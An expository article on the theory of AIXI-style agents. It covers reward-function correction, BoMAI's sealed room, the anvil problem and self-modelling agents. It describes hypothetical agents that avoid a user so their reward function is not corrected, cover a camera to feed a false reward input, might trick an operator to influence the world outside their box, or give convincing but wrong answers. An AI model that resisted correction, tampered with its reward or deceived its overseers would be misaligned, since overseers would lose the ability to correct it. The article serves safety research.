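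The agent may still resist correction. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can visit the user, who corrects the function, or tiles that change it directly.

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes the function to reward both, then collects both |
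| Uses the current function and foresees that a new function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses the current function and plans as if it would guide all later actions | Doesn't avoid the user, so the function gets corrected and it collects diamonds |

The agent in the last row has no incentive to influence the reward function if the function affects the world only through the agent's actions and the reward for a state does not depend on what the function is at that time. To conclude that the second-row agent's only incentive regarding the function is to preserve it, we must also assume that the function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might change the function just to see how the user reacts.

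This principle does not solve the camera problem. If the reward function is "the number in the image", covering the lens leaves the function unchanged but gives it a false input. As a solution, Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to calculate rewards from the agent's beliefs. An agent that has put up the paper still believes that the box behind it shows 0.6, so its reward would be 0.6.

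The belief-based method requires a reward function that can correctly interpret the agent's internal beliefs, and observations that sometimes reveal whether the task is complete. The agent must also have no incentive to alter the model that forms its beliefs, and whether it has one again depends on how it plans for future changes. Cohen objects that the method works only in a known environment, because nobody can write a good enough model of the real world by hand. Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to learn its model, but then the designers must work out what the learned beliefs mean.

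A reward function that depends on the entire history can also prevent false inputs, at least in theory. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, the function can reward the agent only while it follows that policy. But a designer who knew such a policy could program it directly.

### BoMAI and the sealed room

BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) still learns where its reward comes from, but Cohen and colleagues try to make outside interference useless to it. They put its computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI shows text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps give a reward of 0.

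BoMAI maximises only the reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that reward. Taking over the world would come too late to increase it, so the third premise fails. BoMAI can still learn from all its earlier episodes, because how far ahead an agent plans doesn't limit how much of its past it can use.

The room matters as well as the short horizon. In the podcast, Cohen considers an agent that cares only about the next hour, as measured by a clock. If it could break the clock within an hour and a half, it might be able to extend the hour indefinitely. The designers therefore have to ask how long the agent would need to break the clock, as well as how long it would need to take over the world.

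Like Mentee, BoMAI explores by deferring to a human mentor, but it defers for a whole episode at a time. It too is guaranteed to defer less and less and eventually earn at least as much reward as the mentor, provided that its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy and that its prior has finite entropy.

These guarantees don't remove the ambiguity about reward. BoMAI might give weight to the hypothesis that its reward is the number the computer stores rather than the number the operator types. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that later changes the stored number. As with the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit the data as long as nobody has tampered with the memory.

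Cohen and colleagues respond with a prior that multiplies a hypothesis's weight by a factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, for each cell of memory the hypothesis needs during an episode. A hypothesis that only predicts events in the room can leave its model of the outside world unchanged during the episode and update it between episodes, when memory use is not penalized. A hypothesis in which outside events affect the current reward has to model those events during the episode. If this takes ten additional cells, its weight falls by a factor of about 1,000 when $\beta$ is 1/2, and by a factor of $10^{20}$ when $\beta$ is 0.01.

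BoMAI plans with its single most probable hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ approaches zero, so does the chance that BoMAI keeps returning to hypotheses in which outside interference affects its current reward. The theorem needs three further assumptions:

- The room lets no information out during an episode.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- Every sufficiently accurate hypothesis of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true environment.

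There is little evidence for the memory assumption. For each of ten control tasks on a public leaderboard, Cohen and colleagues recorded the smallest neural network that scored above the median. Two tasks with 24 state variables needed layers 400 and 1,600 units wide, while tasks with two to four variables needed only 8 to 24 units. This suggests that larger environments take more memory to model, but the comparison is between unrelated tasks, while the assumption is about adding an outside world to the same room. The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary.

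The safety theorem also does not specify when BoMAI stops considering outside interference, so it does not rule out an attempt in the early episodes. A smaller $\beta$ makes BoMAI safer in the long run but can lower the prior weight of the true environment, which weakens the bound on how much help BoMAI needs from the mentor.

BoMAI also has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable, because people can discover such errors and adjust the system without risking a catastrophe. However, BoMAI can't act on the world directly, so it can help other people only through what the operator understands and takes out of the room.

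## Testing by an agent that does not see itself as part of the world

Holding a sheet of paper in front of a camera does not damage the agent's computer. But a robot with hands could also run tests on that computer, and a dualist agent may misjudge what it would lose by them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls an agent "dualistic" if it exists outside its environment and interacts with it only in fixed ways. AIXI is such an agent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player.

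### Why AIXI is dualist

AIXI's action rule treats the agent as separate from the world. It takes a maximum over every later action, with no term for the possibility that something else, such as a damaged processor, determines the action. AIXI therefore values every later step of a plan as if it will still be there to pick the best action, even if the plan would damage its hardware.

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program, and no program can compute AIXI's choices. The hypotheses therefore exclude any world that contains a machine running AIXI, and no evidence can make AIXI believe in such a world. At most, AIXI can believe in a world with a machine that behaves much like AIXI.

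Hutter's AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, can't consider a full model of itself either. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per decision, but it needs roughly $t \cdot 2^l$ steps itself. When $l$ is 1,000, that is about $10^{301}$ times the step limit for those programs. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that Solomonoff induction is a poor foundation for AI because of its dualism, not because it is incomputable.

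### The anvil

*Anvil Problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI and AIXItl would sooner or later drop an anvil on their own heads "just to see what happens". His reason is that neither can conceive of an outside event that changes how it computes its choices.

AIXI runs a test only if it expects to gain reward by it, not out of curiosity. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1/2 per step, has a discount factor of 0.999, and assigns a 1% probability to the hypothesis that dropping an anvil on its computer will raise its reward to 1 per step from then on. If it expects to lose only one step of reward when the test fails, it drops the anvil, because 1% is above the roughly 0.1% chance of success it needs. If it expects to lose all later reward, it needs a chance above 50%, so it leaves the anvil alone. Dualism is dangerous here because it can lead the agent to mistake a permanent loss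 for a temporary one.

AIXI can foresee the permanent loss, because it gives some weight to every computable world, including one in which a falling anvil is followed by a black image and zero reward forever. It needs no concept of death to avoid this outcome. It can also learn from other machines that cameras, motors and radio receivers stop working when crushed, because a program can simulate all of these parts.

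It is harder for AIXI to learn that it needs its processor, because in its hypotheses the actions reach the motors from outside the world. A hypothesis in which well-chosen actions keep arriving after the processor breaks therefore fits everything the agent has seen. An anvil would probably crush enough other parts for the agent to avoid it. But if heat slowly corrupted the processor's memory and left the camera and motors intact, AIXI might see no reason to avoid the heat.

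### Learning from smaller damage

Engineers could try to teach the agent by interfering with its hardware in harmless ways. If a fault makes the left arm move whenever the agent chooses the right one, a program can describe the fault, so a world with that fault is just another environment to AIXI.

What AIXI learns from such interference depends on which action its history records. Suppose the agent would have pressed left, but an electrode in its processor makes it press right, and its history records "right". The usual version of AIXI takes this record at face value, so it learns what the right button does but nothing about the electrode.

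A modified version ignores the record and recalculates what it would have chosen at each past step. It calculates that it chose left, but after an electrode entered its processor, its body pressed the right button. From this it can learn that interfering with the processor changes what its body does, and that crushing the processor would probably change this permanently. A commenter on *AIXI and Existential Despair* argues that engineers could teach such an agent to avoid the anvil.

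A theorem supports this idea by showing that, if the interference follows a computable rule, the modified agent earns exactly as much as an undamaged AIXI would earn in a world with the interference built in. However, the theorem assumes that the agent can work out exactly what AIXI would have done, and a real approximation makes mistakes. After gaining computing power, it might recalculate an old decision, get a different answer, and mistake its own earlier error for interference, a case that no proof covers.

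The designers could also lower the reward whenever sensors detect damage, much as pain does for people. The agent wouldn't need to know what its body is. A rule that damage lowers reward is shorter than a list of separate dangers with an exception for anvils, so a learner that prefers simple hypotheses should extend the rule to anvils.

This works only for dangers that give some warning. An agent that fully understood its hardware could still fall into a trap it knew nothing about, so any agent that learns by trial and error needs some early guidance. Dualism adds a narrower problem because the usual version of AIXI can't treat evidence about its processor as evidence about its later choices.

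### Existential despair

In the anvil argument, the agent is too sure that its actions will always have an effect. Paul Christiano argues in *AIXI and Existential Despair* that a physical approximation of AIXI may instead come to believe that its actions have no effect.

Christiano imagines an agent in an indestructible box, with one wire for its inputs and another for its outputs. The agent can infer the laws of its universe, which are simple, and picking out the two wires takes about 10,000 additional bits. Two models fit all its data:

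- In Model 1, the agent's outputs determine the signal on the output wire, and everything else follows physical law.
- In Model 2, everything follows physical law, including the signal on the output wire, and the agent's outputs are an input that has no effect.

The models make the same predictions because the physical computer in Model 2 produces the same signal as the agent. They differ only in what they imply would happen if the agent chose something else. Christiano estimates that Model 2 is about 10,000 bits shorter because it doesn't have to specify where the agent's outputs enter the world. That gives it roughly $10^{3010}$ times the weight of Model 1.

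An agent that believed Model 2 would expect the same reward whatever it did, so its choice would depend on stranger models. Christiano's deliberately silly example, Model 3, is the same as Model 2 except that the agent gets a large reward if it ever outputs one particular string of 19 bits. The agent would be eager to try that string. When the large reward didn't come, it would move on to Model 4, in which a different string earns the reward.

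AIXI normally stops testing because testing means giving up reward. Under Model 2 it gives up nothing, and Model 1, under which a wasted action loses reward, has almost no weight. So even a tiny chance of a reward can justify a test. AIXI would also practically never run out of tests, because there are 524,288 strings of 19 bits, and models with strings thousands of bits long are still simpler than Model 1. Christiano expects the real behaviour to be more arbitrary than this orderly search, since many other odd models would influence it too.

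One reply is that the odd models cancel out, because for every model that predicts a reward for a string, another of about the same length predicts a punishment. Christiano thinks exact cancellation is extremely unlikely. A model one bit shorter than another gets twice the weight, and when the leading model predicts the same reward for every action, even a tiny imbalance among the others decides what the agent does.

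Another commenter objects that AIXI's complexity penalty doesn't apply to actions, because its programs receive them as input. On this view, the argument applies mainly to agents whose actions the world can corrupt, or to agents that also try to predict their own actions. The objection weakens the argument but may not refute it, because Model 1 still has to specify where the actions enter the physical world.

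Exact AIXI is safer, since no program can compute the outputs that Model 2 must reproduce. An approximation might also avoid the problem, because it can't simulate a universe that contains itself. It can therefore check only a few of Model 2's predictions about the output wire, but nearly all of Model 1's. If it treats each unchecked bit as a coin toss, Model 2 loses its advantage after about 10,000 such bits. Christiano considers this a fragile defence, because it relies on the agent failing to realise something. People can't simulate their own brains either, yet many of them believe that physical law governs what they do.

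### When thinking has side effects

A physical agent affects the world by computing as well as by acting. Two small games show how this can hurt AIXItl.

In one example, a robot that runs AIXItl carries cargo worth \$1 and meets another robot with cargo worth \$100. The other robot will trade only if it can look at the first eight registers of AIXItl's machine and find a short, fixed program that commits to the trade. AIXItl controls only its output register, so it can't put the required program in place, however many times it plays. The designers could connect its output to the program registers, but the agent might then overwrite itself at the first step, and the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply to it.

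The other game is less contrived. Two agents receive 2 each if both cooperate. The first could exploit the second for 3, but only after a long computation that would heat up its hardware. The second can measure the heat and defects if it detects any, which leaves both with 1. As the first agent, AIXItl never gets more than 1, because it searches through an enormous number of programs before every move and so always heats up. Its plans can't account for the effects of planning, including the heat and delay involved in planning an experiment.

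An agent's memory is also part of the physical world. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring study agents whose memory the environment can change, and show that in some environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. AIXI computes its posterior as if its record of past percepts were perfect, so an agent with an altered record could draw the wrong conclusion from a well-designed test.

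### Missing probability as death

AIXI's mathematics does contain something that resembles death. Some programs in its class stop producing percepts, so the probabilities they give to the next percept add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies at that step:

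$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

If no percept arrives, the agent has no new history to respond to and never acts again. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises value chooses its actions exactly as if this death were a state with a reward of 0 forever, although nobody specified that value.

The range of rewards therefore matters. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but here it can reverse the agent's choice.

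| Rewards | Value of a safe job | Value of certain death | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Stays alive |
| The same rewards minus 1 | −0.5 | 0 | Dies |

Martin and colleagues prove both results for an agent that knows the true environment. They tentatively suggest using the second as a safeguard, by giving an agent negative rewards so that it destroys itself once it is capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to die would be a serious design problem.

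AIXI doesn't know the true environment, and it can't learn about death in the usual way. In the risky world, the robot's rope bridge has a 1% chance of breaking on each crossing, which would stop the percepts. AIXI also considers a safe world that is identical except that the percepts never stop. Each crossing it survives multiplies the weight of the risky world, relative to the safe one, by 0.99. If the safe world takes 10 more bits to describe, it becomes more probable than the risky one after 690 crossings.

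A person watching the robot would also grow more confident in the bridge after 690 safe crossings. But the person could see the bridge break and learn from it, whereas the robot would never receive a percept that was evidence for the risky world. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, given the actions it takes, shrinks to zero whatever the true risk is.

The estimate needn't shrink for actions that AIXI avoids. If one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps. The hypotheses that the jump is safe and that it is deadly then predict the same percepts, so their relative weights don't change and AIXI continues to believe that jumping might kill it.

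This limits the plan to teach an agent through smaller damage. Interference helps if it has visible effects, such as making an arm move the wrong way. Light blows that usually do nothing but occasionally destroy the processor would mislead the agent, because each one it survived would make it more confident that blows are harmless.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a broad class of utility functions, which assign a number to each possible history. Some histories end, so the designer has to choose a value for an ending instead of leaving it at 0 by default. The function also has to be continuous, which roughly means that very distant events make little difference to its value. Otherwise, there may be no best policy. For example, an agent that gets an undiscounted reward of $1 - 1/t$ for first pressing a button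 at step $t$ can always do better by waiting one more step.

They also question whether missing probability should count as death, since they know of no strong argument that it tends to appear when the agent would really die. It arises because some programs stop making predictions, which might only mean that the hypothesis gives no information about what comes next. In that case, the agent could use the Choquet integral to consider every way of filling in the missing probability and judge a plan by the worst one.

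In one of their examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the percepts stop before the reward arrives. The weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If missing probability means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. If it means ignorance, the worst that can happen after the percepts stop is a reward of 1 per step, the smallest possible reward in this example. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses action 2.

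Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations give the same value when no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward. The Choquet version also has a computational advantage, because under suitable conditions a program can approximate its values from below. But Wyeth and Hutter don't think ignorance alone justifies pessimism, and they suggest that redistributing the missing probability in a well-founded way might be better.

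### Predicting one's own actions

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to let it predict its actions along with its percepts. Hutter raised this possibility in 2003. In their work on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter study the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's universal distribution to the whole history, and its belief in a hypothesis $\nu$ becomes

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}a_t) = w(\nu)\, \frac{\nu(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)}$$

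Here $\nu$ gives a probability to the actions as well as the percepts, and $\xi_U$ is the universal distribution over both, so the agent's own actions count as evidence. For example, an agent might have two equally likely hypotheses. In the first, the agent presses left 90% of the time and left gives a reward of 1. In the second, it presses left 10% of the time and left gives no reward. Ordinary AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 from pressing left. Joint AIXI expects 0.9, because pressing left would raise the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9.

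Such an agent can fail to learn a very simple world, such as one where each percept copies the agent's last action, a 0 or a 1. Wyeth and Hutter adapt a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to show that, for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the copied percepts shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI's mixture always assigns these percepts a probability at least as large as the prior weight of the copying world.

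Joint AIXI differs in that its hypotheses must also account for the actions. The bad sequences are incomputable, and the proof constructs them adversarially from the predictor's own forecasts. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would fail in practice.

Normalising the distribution, so that the probabilities at each step add up to one, removes this failure. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised version learns to predict every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are, as long as the percepts never stop. So in the copying world, the unnormalised agent keeps assigning the lost probability to there being no percept at all, rather than to the wrong percept. If we read missing probability as death, joint AIXI keeps assigning probability to its own death in a world where nothing can kill it.

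These theorems concern predictions after the actions that the agent takes. They don't show that it will try the actions it needs to try.

### Reflective oracles

Another approach is to enlarge the class of hypotheses to include the agent, by giving programs access to a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether another program will output a 1 with a probability above some threshold, even if the other program uses the same oracle. A program could also query the oracle about itself and then output the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random when the probability equals the threshold, so with a threshold of one half, this program outputs a 1 exactly half the time.

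*Reflective Oracles* (2015) points out that a version of Solomonoff induction could consider every program that uses a reflective oracle and still be such a program itself, so it could predict a world that contains it. Leike proves the corresponding result for agents. The best policy for a mixture over these programs is also one of them, so an environment may contain other Bayesian agents of equal power.

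Unlike AIXI, reflective AIXI could watch someone crush a machine that runs its program and hold an accurate hypothesis about what happened. But it still treats its actions as inputs to the world, so it would have to learn that crushing one particular machine ends its own influence.

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent approach that other researchers may underrate. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program could produce better and better approximations of the agent. The agent's main limitation is that it has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own hardware.

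Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows that a reflective predictor also learns the copying rule, without a separate normalisation step. The result covers rules that involve chance, for which the question is still open in the case of ordinary normalised induction. If a computable rule fixes the probabilities of some bits and leaves the rest open, the expected sum of the squared errors on those bits is at most

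$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot (K + C)$$

Here $K$ is the length of the rule in bits and $C$ is a constant. This is Solomonoff's bound with a constant added, but it holds even if no computable process generates the remaining bits. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The oracle ensures that this hypothesis belongs to the class.

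### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions instead of searching through possible futures. It is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, so it values a test by what it expects to do with the result.

In the two-button example, after one press of left and with three equally weighted steps to go, AIXI expects a total of 1.67 if it tries right first and 1.5 if it keeps pressing left, so it tries right. Self-AIXI would choose differently if it predicted that, after its next press, it would press each button half the time whatever it found. A test has little value to an agent that doesn't expect to act on the result. Self-AIXI would expect 1.17 from trying right first and 1.33 from pressing left first, so it would press left.

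According to *A Model-Free Universal AI*, the original proof that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal relied on unjustified assumptions. The paper repairs the result by having the agent act randomly at a small fixed rate, which brings its value to within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best. Self-AIXI's real policy must also be among the policies it considers, so that its self-model can be correct. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to meet this requirement.

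Self-prediction could help with the anvil problem. Self-AIXI can give some weight to the policy "act sensibly until something heavy hits the processor, then act at random". If light damage made it act strangely, it would update its beliefs about its own policy and expect less reward after heavier damage. The usual version of AIXI doesn't learn this from its own odd behaviour. However, Self-AIXI's prior treats the agent and the environment as independent, so learning about circuits in general teaches it nothing about itself.

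### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* does not assume this independence. In its framework, MUPI, each hypothesis describes a whole universe that generates the agent's actions along with everything else. MUPI uses reflective oracles so that the true universe can be among the hypotheses.

| Agent | Predicts its own actions | Its action counts as evidence about the world | A hypothesis can contain the agent exactly |
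|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | No | No |
| Joint AIXI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reflective AIXI | No | No | Yes |
| Self-AIXI with a reflective oracle | Yes | No | Yes |
| MUPI agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the program can use the same code twice. The universal prior therefore gives more weight to universes in which other agents resemble the agent using the prior. A MUPI agent that saw an anvil destroy a similar robot could conclude that an anvil would destroy it too, without testing this on itself.

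Treating actions as evidence can also make a dangerous test look safe. Suppose a MUPI agent is 90% sure that an anvil would destroy it. Agents like it drop the anvil 1% of the time in universes where that is true, and 50% of the time in universes where anvils are harmless. If the agent imagines dropping the anvil and updates on that choice, the probability that the anvil is harmless rises from 10% to 85%. The inference is sound if the agent's choice depends on which universe it is in. If it drops the anvil only because of this calculation, those frequencies no longer apply, and the anvil may well destroy it.

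The paper proves that MUPI agents eventually respond almost optimally to their own beliefs if the true universe is among their hypotheses. As with AIXI, those beliefs can stay wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, a MUPI agent that wrongly believes a routine hardware repair would destroy it may refuse the repair forever.
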